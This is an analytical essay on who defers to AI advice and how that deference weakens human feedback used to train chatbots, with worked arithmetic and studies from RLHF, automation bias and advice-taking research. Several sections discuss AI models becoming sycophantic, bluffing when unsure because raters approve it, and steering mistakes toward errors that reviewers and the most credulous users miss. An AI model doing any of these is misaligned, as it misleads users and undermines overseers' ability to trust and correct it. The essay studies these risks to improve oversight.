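# Who Defers to AI Advice, and What This Does to Human Oversight

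## Deference to AI and oversight by feedback

Deference to AI means adopting an AI system's answer in place of one's own judgement, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers first studied it by asking whether people such as doctors and pilots make better decisions with the machine or without it. With chatbots, deference also affects training, because the companies that build them ask users and hired raters whether answers were good and train later models on the replies. This feedback is a form of human oversight, and it works only as well as the people giving it can tell good answers from bad ones.

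Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The chatbot gives a clear, friendly answer of thirty days, but the law where the tenant lives requires sixty. The tenant has no reason to doubt the answer, so he presses the thumbs-up button. If the chatbot is Claude, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional training signal. In such a dataset, the tenant's click would be recorded as approval of a wrong answer.

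A single rating has little effect, and random mistakes largely cancel out in a big dataset, so the concern is systematic mistakes. If the people who follow AI advice most readily also notice its errors least, and they supply much of the feedback, then more wrong answers will be rated as correct than if average people had rated them. Models trained on those ratings may learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones.

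### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Deference to AI can turn out well or badly, so researchers use narrower terms for the failures. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse of automation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues also stress that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A person can distrust a system and still use its answer because a deadline is near. Their examples of over-reliance include lawyers who had the training to look up cases but filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented.

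How often people follow AI advice is a poor measure of their discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two users each accept 80 of its answers. One accepts exactly the 80 right answers. The other accepts 80 at random, and so accepts about 16 wrong answers and rejects about 16 right ones. The two users defer equally often, but only the first discriminates between right and wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition of "appropriate reliance" based on this ability and the willingness to act on it.

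To measure deference, an experimenter usually needs the person's first answer, the AI's advice, and the person's final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a switch from a right answer to wrong advice as over-reliance, and a switch from a wrong answer to right advice as correct reliance. When the first answer already agrees with the advice, the experimenter can't tell whether the person relied on it. This is a problem outside the laboratory, because a thumbs-up doesn't record the person's first answer. If the tenant already believed that thirty days was the rule, the click would look the same but would come from a shared mistake rather than deference.

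Automation bias is an older idea, from research on cockpits and control rooms. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for both in one task. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists of medicines on a simulated hospital system, and each list contained one drug that was dangerous for the patient. In some scenarios the software did not flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. A student who prescribed the dangerous drug made an error of omission, and one who dropped the safe drug made an error of commission.

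Omission is the easier of the two to overlook in a chatbot's answer. An answer about rent increases may be accurate but leave out an exemption that applies to the tenant. A user who has never heard of the exemption will not rate the answer lower for omitting it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Being aware of this tendency may do little to prevent it. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check against a drug reference built into the software. The students still missed the dangerous drug in 78% of the scenarios with faulty alerts, compared with 49% when they had no alerts.

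### How approval becomes training

Human verdicts shape model behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts with a model that can already follow instructions because developers have trained it on example answers.

The model first writes two or more answers to the same prompt. People then compare them, often on a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to a plain choice of winner. Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$, and in the most common version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

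$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. In the last step the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, developers look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

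$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes drifting too far from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that made this method standard, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies now repeat the process many times, with fresh data and updated reward models.

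The score predicts how much raters will approve of an answer. These formulas contain no term for truth, so the score tracks correctness only as far as the raters do. Lambert adds that the preferred answer in a comparison is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. If raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn that preference just as it learns any other.

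### Paid raters and ordinary users

It matters who these raters are. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. A developer contracts with a data vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions, receives the data in weekly batches and discards poor work. The raters typically see two answers side by side, and they may not have asked the question themselves.

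User feedback comes only from people who choose to give it. They judge answers to their own questions, usually one at a time with no alternative to compare. People often ask because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to grade the reply. Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, an open research question inspired by the researcher John Schulman. The question concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, but having someone else judge the answers would also be relevant to deference.

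Developers may also know little about an individual user's reliability. Anthropic detaches feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with that user's other conversations. This is good for privacy, but it probably also makes it hard to give less weight to feedback from someone who approves everything.

Paying raters does not guarantee that they won't defer to AI either. Developers have started experimenting with AI assistants that help raters check facts, and raters can defer to these assistants. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of such assistance, found both over-reliance and under-reliance, depending on what the assistant displayed. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-written feedback has little noise and more bias. That seems plausible for matters of taste. For facts that raters cannot check,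 the low bias of human data is an assumption, and it would be wrong if raters who defer more are also more likely to miss errors.

Human approval is only one of several signals used in current post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers, sometimes against a written set of principles (Anthropic's "constitutional AI") or a checklist for the particular prompt. According to Lambert, one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one AI judgement costs less than a cent. For mathematics and some other tasks, a program can check the result automatically, so a rater's deference cannot affect the score, but no program can check most advice about a quarrel with a landlord. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role, and Lambert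 reports that leading companies guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. AI judges may share some of the problem, since a judge that learned from human approval could inherit its raters' blind spots.

The weight given to each signal can matter as much as the choice of signals. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. The company's early assessment was that the user-feedback signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. User approval also influenced the decision to launch. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the small group of users who had tried it and liked it. The episode is evidence that relying on user approval can make a model worse. It is weaker evidence about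 deference, because people can enjoy flattery without believing it.

### When deferring is reasonable

Heavy deference can be reasonable. Suppose a person answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time and has an adviser who is right 90% of the time. If the person cannot tell which of the adviser's answers are wrong, the best policy is to follow all of them, which gives 90% accuracy. Following the adviser on a random half of the questions lowers this to 75%. Doing better than 90% requires some ability to spot the adviser's errors. Overruling the adviser improves accuracy only when the person's doubt is strong enough to make their own answer more likely to be right than the adviser's.

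Checking also takes time and attention. Ibrahim and colleagues describe people as having limited mental capacity and falling back on a model's output when a task demands more than they have. This helps explain why people in a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines of varying accuracy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the United States Military Academy with the general public, cites this finding, calls it paradoxical, and attributes it to human factors and training. Some of it may be good sense, because someone who checks a hundred answers and finds one error has learned that checking is rarely worthwhile.

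Raees and Papangelis take a stricter view, that users who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well but are "merely complying", and that their reliance is not appropriate. Sharma and colleagues hold that deference is not inherently a problem and point to children who follow their parents' guidance. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Compliance is a good strategy for a person who wants the right answer and cannot check it, but it is useless when the person's job is to catch the system's errors. The user in the example above, following a sound policy, would approve every wrong answer the adviser gave. The false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that a person marks as right or good, would be 100%.

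Better AI makes this tension worse because it strengthens the case for deferring and makes the remaining errors harder to spot. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens. They do not propose to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

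### Who consults, who follows, whose verdict counts

Whether deference, reasonable or not, damages feedback depends on three easily confused factors: who consults an AI, who follows it when it is wrong, and whose verdict the developer records. A programmer who consults an assistant all day may test every suggestion before using it, while a neighbour who asks it something once a month may believe every answer. Neither affects the feedback data unless they rate an answer.

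Studying who asks an AI for advice, who follows it and who rates it requires different kinds of evidence. An experiment that gives everyone the same AI advice can show who follows wrong answers, but not who would have asked for advice. Usage records show who asks, but seldom whether the answer was right. Ratings show what people clicked, but not what they believed beforehand or what the majority who gave no rating thought. Selection effects, which arise when the people who use, follow or rate an AI differ from those who do not, can distort all three kinds of evidence. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with feedback from Claude users. The share of rated conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the conversations had changed or different people had started giving feedback.

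## How a link between deference and ability would change feedback

We can use simple arithmetic to work out whether heavy users spoil feedback. Suppose a group of people use the same assistant and judge every answer. Person $i$ asks $r_i$ questions a day, catches a share $d_i$ of the wrong answers, and approves the wrong ones they miss. For now, we assume the assistant is wrong equally often for everyone.

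The average person catches a share $E[d]$ of errors. A training dataset is made of answers, however, and someone who asks eight questions contributes eight verdicts. The share of wrong answers that users catch in the whole dataset is therefore

$$\frac{E[rd]}{E[r]} = E[d] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,d)}{E[r]}.$$

This follows from dividing the definition of covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,d) = E[rd] - E[r]E[d]$, by $E[r]$. Since $E[r]$ is positive, the catch rate per answer falls below the average person's rate exactly when the covariance is negative, meaning that people who ask more tend to catch less.

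Suppose half the users ask 8 questions a day and catch 20% of errors, while the other half ask 2 and catch 60%. The average person catches 40%, but the heavy users supply 80% of the verdicts, so the catch rate per answer is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%, or 28%. The formula gives the same result: the covariance is −0.6 and the average user asks 5 questions, so the correction is −0.6 / 5, or −0.12. Users therefore approve 72% of the wrong answers in the dataset, but would approve 60% if the developer gave each person the same number of answers to judge.

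### How much a weak link matters

Network scientists know this identity from the friendship paradox, the fact that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Popular people turn up on many lists of friends, just as heavy users turn up in many rows of a dataset. *Generalized Friendship Paradoxes in Network Science* (2025) restates the general rule: any attribute, such as wealth, is higher on average among friends exactly when it correlates positively with the number of friends. Jo and Eom (2014), in *Generalized friendship paradox in networks with tunable degree-attribute correlation*, write the correction in a form that is useful here too. With $\rho$ for the correlation between use and catch rate, and $\sigma$ for standard deviations, it is

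$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_d}{E[r]}.$$

The size of the effect depends on how unevenly people use the assistant as well as on the correlation. In the worked example, the correlation is −1 because there are only two kinds of people, and the standard deviation of use is 0.6 times the average. With a more believable correlation of −0.2 and everything else unchanged, the catch rate would fall only from 40% to 37.6%. If a small group asked most of the questions, so that the standard deviation was twice the average, the same weak correlation would lower the catch rate to 32%.

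Companies that test products on their users face a milder version of the problem. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) shows that a person who is active on a share $p$ of days has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of appearing in an experiment that lasts $k$ days. In a one-week test, a person active one day in ten has about a 52% chance of appearing, while a person active nine days in ten is almost certain to appear. A developer who uses such a test to decide on a launch gives too little weight to light users, even if the test counts each participant once.

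The result in the example depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant is wrong equally often for everyone. Experienced users may have learned which questions it handles well. If it were wrong on 5% of the heavy users' questions and 20% of the light users', each group would receive 0.4 wrong answers per person per day, and the catch rate would return to 40%. Strictly, $r_i$ should count the wrong answers that a person receives.

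### When the weighting changes what training rewards

A false approval rate of 72% instead of 60% harms training only if it changes which answer scores higher. Suppose the assistant does not know the answer to a question and can either bluff or admit that it is not sure. Suppose also that heavy and light users both approve of the honest reply 65% of the time. If the bluffs are always wrong, the average person approves of them 60% of the time, so the honest reply would score higher if all users counted equally. But heavy users count for more in the dataset, and this weighting alone raises approval of the bluffs to 72%, so training favours bluffing.

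However, the extra weight of heavy users changes which behavior training rewards only under fairly special conditions. Some bluffs are right by luck, and people presumably approve of those. If one bluff in five were right, even the average person would approve of 68% of bluffs, and training would reward bluffing over honesty without the extra weight of heavy users. With these numbers, that weight decides the outcome only if fewer than one bluff in eight is right. If bluffs are right more often than that, people's ordinary failure to notice errors is enough to make training reward bluffing.

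### Unequal rating

Users do not rate every answer. In the public deployment of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, they liked about 4% of the larger model's turns and disliked about 3%, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Developers still train on such sparse signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) turns a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply into a reward. Its criteria for a good signal are that it is plentiful, correlates with long-term satisfaction and has a clear meaning, but they do not include correctness.

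If satisfied users rate more often than disappointed ones, this adds to the effect of heavy use. Suppose 10% of satisfied users rate an answer, and 5% of those who notice an error do. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, 720 satisfy the user and get 72 thumbs up. Users catch the other 280 and give 14 thumbs down, so 84% of the ratings are positive. Annoyed users may instead be more likely to rate. If the two rates were swapped, only 56% of the ratings would be positive, which is better than the average person's 60%.

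Some people also rate far more than others. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that three quarters had given thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Just over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. So for a dataset of ratings, $r_i$ should be the number of wrong answers a person rates, which means a light user who rates every answer can outweigh a heavy user who rates none.

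Feedback also depends on the kind of reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve deployed chatbots, found that people often give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. Such a model could plausibly also score an honest "I am not sure" too low. The developers judged thumbs-up predictions unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

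Disappointed users may also leave. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of users are satisfied and a bad experience lowers a person's chance of returning by 30 percentage points. In a survey of active users, 68% would then be satisfied. If catching errors puts people off, those who catch the most will ask fewer questions the next month. This could create a negative covariance between the ability to catch errors and the number of questions asked, even if everyone started out asking the same number.

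### The circularity trap

To find out whether deference and ability are linked, a researcher has to measure them separately, which is easy to get wrong. If the researcher scores deference by how often people follow wrong advice and ability by how often they reject it, each person's two scores add up to 100%, so the correlation between them is exactly −1. Any group whose scores vary would produce this result, including people who answer by tossing coins.

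Measuring deference by all the advice a person follows, right or wrong, reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of the questions, a fifth of the deference score still consists of missed errors.

Scoring ability by how well people do with the AI's help creates a bias in the opposite direction. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can copy every answer and score as well as the AI, so the most deferential people look highly able. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) treat this as the central difficulty in testing how well job candidates work with an AI. They define a test item's "AI floor" as the success rate of the easiest available strategy, such as pasting in the AI's output, and they measure the candidate's own understanding with the AI switched off.

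Ability here means how well someone performs without help, which differs from skill at working with an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) estimated both for 667 people and found them distinct. Users who were better at inferring other people's perspectives did better with the AI, but not when working alone.

Unaided ability still matters for catching errors, because a person who would have made the same mistake as the AI has no reason to object. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of a person who answers a two-choice question, sees the AI's answer and may then switch. The part of it that concerns wrong advice implies a catch rate of

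$$d = p\,(1-f),$$

where $p$ is the person's unaided accuracy and $f$ is how often they give up a right answer when the AI contradicts it. The formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, and that human and AI mistakes are independent. A specialist who is right 90% of the time but gives way in half of all disagreements catches 45% of the AI's errors. A stubborn amateur who is right 55% of the time and gives way once in ten catches about 50%. A developer who knew only how able these two people were would trust the wrong one.

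### Separating skill from leniency

People can follow wrong advice because they cannot tell it from right advice, or because they accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI systems, and Berger and colleagues adopt this approach to study advice.

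The theory assumes that every piece of advice leaves a person with some impression of how sound it is. Right advice makes a better impression on average, but with a lot of overlap. The person accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make, in standard deviations. (It is unrelated to the catch rate $d$.) The response bias $c$ describes the threshold, with negative values for people who accept readily. If $H$ is the share of right advice that a person follows and $F$ the share of wrong advice,

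$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. These versions of the formulas assume that impressions of right advice are as spread out as impressions of wrong advice.

If person A follows right advice 95% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time, and person B follows them 75% and 60% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points for both. But $d'$ is about 0.80 for A and 0.42 for B, so by this measure A, who defers more, is better at telling right advice from wrong. This is because 80% and 95% are farther apart along the bell curve's horizontal axis than 60% and 75% are.

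A is nevertheless the worse source of feedback. A approves 80% of wrong answers and B approves 60%, and only those approvals enter the dataset. A is too lenient ($c$ is about −1.24, against −0.46 for B). If A became as strict as B and kept the same discrimination, A would follow about 81% of right advice and 52% of wrong advice, which is better than B on both measures. A would benefit from a reason to be suspicious, while B mainly needs to know more about the subject.

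These estimates are unstable when acceptance rates are close to 0% or 100%. In an experiment with 20 pieces of right advice, one more rejection would lower A's acceptance rate from 95% to 90% and A's $d'$ from 0.80 to 0.44, removing nearly all of A's lead over B. Studies that compare individuals by $d'$ therefore need many trials per person, especially for people who accept almost all advice.

Leniency is not universal either. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, suspected deepfakes, hotel reviews and similar cases. When the AI contradicted their first answer, people took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, so these people were reluctant to take advice and not very good at judging when to take it. In the five datasets that allowed a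 comparison by unaided ability, high and low performers did not differ systematically in discrimination or leniency, though results from other experiments and field studies are mixed.

### Why the link might be weak

People decide whether to ask an AI, or defer to it, partly based on how confident they feel. They cannot observe their own ability directly, and confidence is only a rough guide to it. So people who know less may not defer more, even though it seems natural that they would.

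Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev (2022), in *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy*, measured how strongly people's confidence is related to their accuracy. They pooled 213 datasets with 9,132 participants, who made decisions such as which way a pattern tilted or whether a word had appeared on an earlier list, and rated their confidence each time. Within each dataset, they correlated people's average confidence with their average accuracy. The overall correlation was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). More confident people were more accurate on the whole, but differences in confidence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

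The correlation was 0.35 for memory tasks and 0.13 for perception, perhaps because people have more practice at expressing doubt about a memory than about a faint image. It was lower, at 0.08, when people rated their confidence on a continuous scale. Jin and colleagues call 0.22 a medium effect by the standards of psychology, and they point to a review of 22 earlier meta-analyses that found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's self-evaluations and their performance.

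If ability affected deference only through confidence, and confidence correlated with deference at −0.5, then ability and deference would correlate at 0.22 × −0.5, or −0.11. A correlation of that size between use and catch rate would lower the catch rate in the worked example from 40% to 38.7%. This estimate is rough, because the −0.5 is a guess and none of the tasks involved advice from an AI. People also defer out of habit, haste or trust in the AI, and any of these could strengthen the link or reverse it.

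The meta-analysis compares people with one another. As Jin and colleagues point out, we can learn little from its result about how well individuals can tell which of their own answers are wrong. That kind of self-knowledge could harm feedback even if deference and ability were unrelated across people. Suppose a plumber asks an assistant nine tax questions for every plumbing question, and catches 10% of errors about tax and 90% of errors about plumbing. Averaged over the two subjects, she catches 50%, but she catches only 18% of the errors she meets. The covariance formula also applies here, with subjects in place of people.

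### Random error and shared error

Careless raters do less harm than one might think from these numbers. If everyone pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of the answer, a 60% approval rate for bluffing would become 58%, and a 65% rate for honesty would become 62%. Honesty would still lead by a smaller margin, and with enough ratings a developer could see this clearly. But more data does not remove errors that raters share. If 72% of users approve of a bluff because it is convincing, a hundred times as many ratings will only give a more exact estimate of 72%.

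The usual statistical correction for unreliable raters deals with carelessness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, explain that the standard reward model treats all annotators as alike, and that ignoring differences in their expertise or attention can bias the rewards. A common remedy gives each annotator a reliability $\beta$, so that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B becomes

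$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)\,]\big),$$

where $r(x,A)$ is the score of an answer, as in the standard recipe, and not a number of questions. With $\beta$ near zero the annotator is tossing a coin, and with a large $\beta$ they nearly always pick the better answer. For any positive $\beta$, however, they pick the better answer more often than not. The formula has no place for an annotator who consistently prefers a convincing mistake.

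Data from Berger and colleagues provide a good test of whether people and AI systems make the same mistakes. They simulated a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie when the first disagrees with the AI. Neither person had seen the AI's answer. If human and AI mistakes were independent, the tiebreaker would be right about equally often whether the first person or the AI was wrong. Tiebreakers were right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. In the rest, they made the same mistake as the AI, which deference cannot explain. Some cases probably mislead both people and AI systems, and the catch-rate formula above is too optimistic about these cases because it assumes that mistakes are independent.

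Raters can also share errors unrelated to an AI's mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two preference datasets and found that inconsistent annotators lean in particular directions, which purely random raters would not do. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Harm is partly a matter of values, so this provides little evidence about factual errors, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that averaging works well when one answer is clearly better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change raters' judgement while they label, and that these distortions persist in the reward model.

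Training can make a small shared error matter more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers human judges who are wrong on only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet. AI systems that learn to win debates before these judges might steer towards those questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, similarly argue that optimising AI-written safety research for approval concentrates its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

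For instance, the 28% catch rate in the worked example might be an average of 50% for obvious errors and 6% for equally common subtle ones. Training on the users' verdicts would penalize the obvious errors much more. If it eliminated only those, the assistant would make half as many mistakes, but users would approve 94% of the ones that remained. A model that could also single out the users who are easiest to convince might push that figure higher.

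## Who takes advice from other people

Psychologists studied which people are easy to convince long before chatbots existed. In their standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, a participant answers a question, sees someone else's answer, and then answers again.

Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2017), in *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, ran a typical advice-taking experiment with 191 students, who estimated 100 flight distances between European capitals. For each pair of cities, a student gave a first estimate and rated their confidence in it. The student then saw an adviser's estimate and gave a final one, which could be any number. The adviser was a previous participant of middling accuracy. Students could earn up to €3 extra for accurate final estimates, so they had a reason to use helpful advice.

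The usual measure of deference in these experiments is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the adviser's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Suppose a student's first estimate is 2,000 km, the adviser says 2,800 km and the student settles on 2,200 km. The student has moved 200 km of the 800 km towards the adviser's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the student ignores the advice and 1 if the student copies it.

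The measure misses some of the influence of advice. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, which happened in 6.6% of trials in this study. According to *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, input from a good adviser who largely agrees with a person barely moves the person's estimate but makes them significantly more confident. Someone who half believed a wrong answer and became sure of it after such advice would therefore show almost no deference on this measure.

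### Most people move too little

How far people should move depends on how good the adviser is. If a person's typical error is $s$, the adviser's is $a$, and the two make independent errors that are as often too high as too low, the expected squared error of a final estimate with weight $w$ is

$$(1-w)^2 s^2 + w^2 a^2.$$

This is smallest when $w = s^2/(s^2+a^2)$. The best weight is 0.5 if the adviser is as accurate as the person, 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half the person's, and 0.2 if it is twice the person's.

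In practice, people usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. A meta-analysis of 346 effect sizes from 17,296 people found that advice received an average weight of 0.39. The true average may be lower, because studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the literature. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when experimenters described the adviser as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when they described the adviser as high in quality. People were right to give better advisers more weight, but the differences were small. By the formula above, 48% is the right weight for an adviser slightly less accurate than oneself, but "high quality" suggests a better adviser than that. People in these experiments therefore usually defer too little, though 32% may be too much for a very poor adviser.

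Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight of 0.39. If everyone moved 39% of the way toward the advice every time, and advisers were as accurate as the people they advised, the expected squared error would be only about 5% above the minimum. Someone who ignored the advice on 22% of questions and averaged it with their own estimate on the rest would have the same average weight, but an error 22% above the minimum. Schultze and colleagues describe earlier work by Soll and Larrick in which some participants often ignored advice, others consistently averaged, and others did some of each.

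People adjust their reliance on an adviser more when they can see how the adviser performs. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants received constant feedback on outcomes. They gave a poor adviser's advice a weight of 0.26 and a good adviser's 0.52. Chatbot users rarely get such constant feedback. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a rent increase, for example, may never find out that the answer was wrong.

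People also deferred more on questions where it is harder to show that the adviser is wrong. When they knew nothing special about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts.

The meta-analysis found no evidence that age, gender or the individualism of a culture predicts advice-taking in adults. It did not analyse expertise or personality, so the evidence on whether less able people defer more comes from individual experiments.

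### Knowledge, assertiveness and confidence

In *Receiving other people's advice* (2004), Yaniv found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. This is sensible, since people should give advice less weight the smaller their own error is. It also fits the worry about feedback, because people who know less defer more.

Schultze and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in personality. Across three studies with 793 students in total, they measured "agency", an assertive and self-reliant disposition, by asking students how well adjectives such as "independent" described them. More agentic students took slightly less advice (a correlation of −0.11) and made slightly smaller errors in their first estimates (−0.09), so their reluctance seems partly justified. But each correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people. In the third study, which was the largest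 and the only preregistered one, the direct correlation between agency and advice-taking was −0.02.

Belief in one's own competence was a better predictor. Students who rated themselves as good at the task took less advice in all three studies. In the first two, they rated themselves after finishing, so some may have been justifying having ignored the advice. In the third, Schultze and colleagues asked for the ratings before giving any advice, and the correlation shrank to −0.14, from −0.35 and −0.39 in the first two.

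*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports a study in which 63 students estimated tuition fees at seven American universities. The weight of advice correlated at −0.45 with students' confidence, close to the −0.5 assumed in the previous section's rough estimate, but at only 0.12 with the size of their initial error. Jin and colleagues found a weak link between confidence and accuracy, so 0.12 is about what one would expect if ability affects deference mainly through confidence. With 63 people, however, it is also compatible with no relationship or a moderate one.

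See and colleagues also showed that confidence can change while ability stays the same. In an online experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Each then spent about two minutes writing about a time they had power, a time they lacked it, or their recent meals. Those who wrote about having power became more confident in the estimates they had already made, which were no more accurate than anyone else's. They gave advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking power and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. The advice was the correct answer rounded to the nearest dollar, so ignoring it could only make their estimates less accurate.

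In a further experiment with real advice of mixed quality, students who had written about power misjudged tuition fees by an average of $10,015, against $8,748 for the others. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.086). Still, if a short writing exercise can change how much people defer, some of the variation in deference has nothing to do with ability, which weakens any link between the two.

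### A strong and a weak adviser in chess

Tournament chess players have official ratings that tell them how good they are, whereas few people know how good they are at guessing flight distances. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports an experiment with 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon. The players judged 20 positions from past games, choosing whether White or Black was ahead and whether by a little or a lot. Chess engines supplied the correct answers.

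Each player judged ten positions in eight minutes, then received an adviser's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to revise. The second round repeated this with ten new positions and a different adviser. One adviser was an International Master, rated above every participant, who got 75% of the positions right. The other was an unrated casual player who got 15% right, which is worse than guessing. The researchers told about half the participants which kind of adviser they had and told the rest that either was equally likely. Each player earned $10 if one answer, drawn at random from their 40 initial and revised answers, was correct.

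Bouacida and colleagues split the players in half by rating. Before any advice, the stronger half got 41.8% of positions right and the weaker half 31.2%. The table shows how often players adopted the adviser's exact answer when it conflicted with their own.

| What players knew about the adviser | Weaker players | Stronger players |
|---|---|---|
| It was the master | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| It could be either | 27.3% | 15.3% |
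| It was the casual player | 14.0% | 9.5% |

The weaker players followed advice more often than the stronger players when they did not know who the adviser was, and slightly more often when they knew it was the casual player. They followed slightly less often than the stronger players when they knew it was the master. The stronger players also responded more to the adviser's identity. They followed the master 33 percentage points more often than the casual player, compared with 25 points for the weaker players. Each half of each treatment had only about 25 players, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. The general tendency for weaker players to follow more is better supported, because a regression across all the answers also found that higher-rated players were more likely to keep their own.

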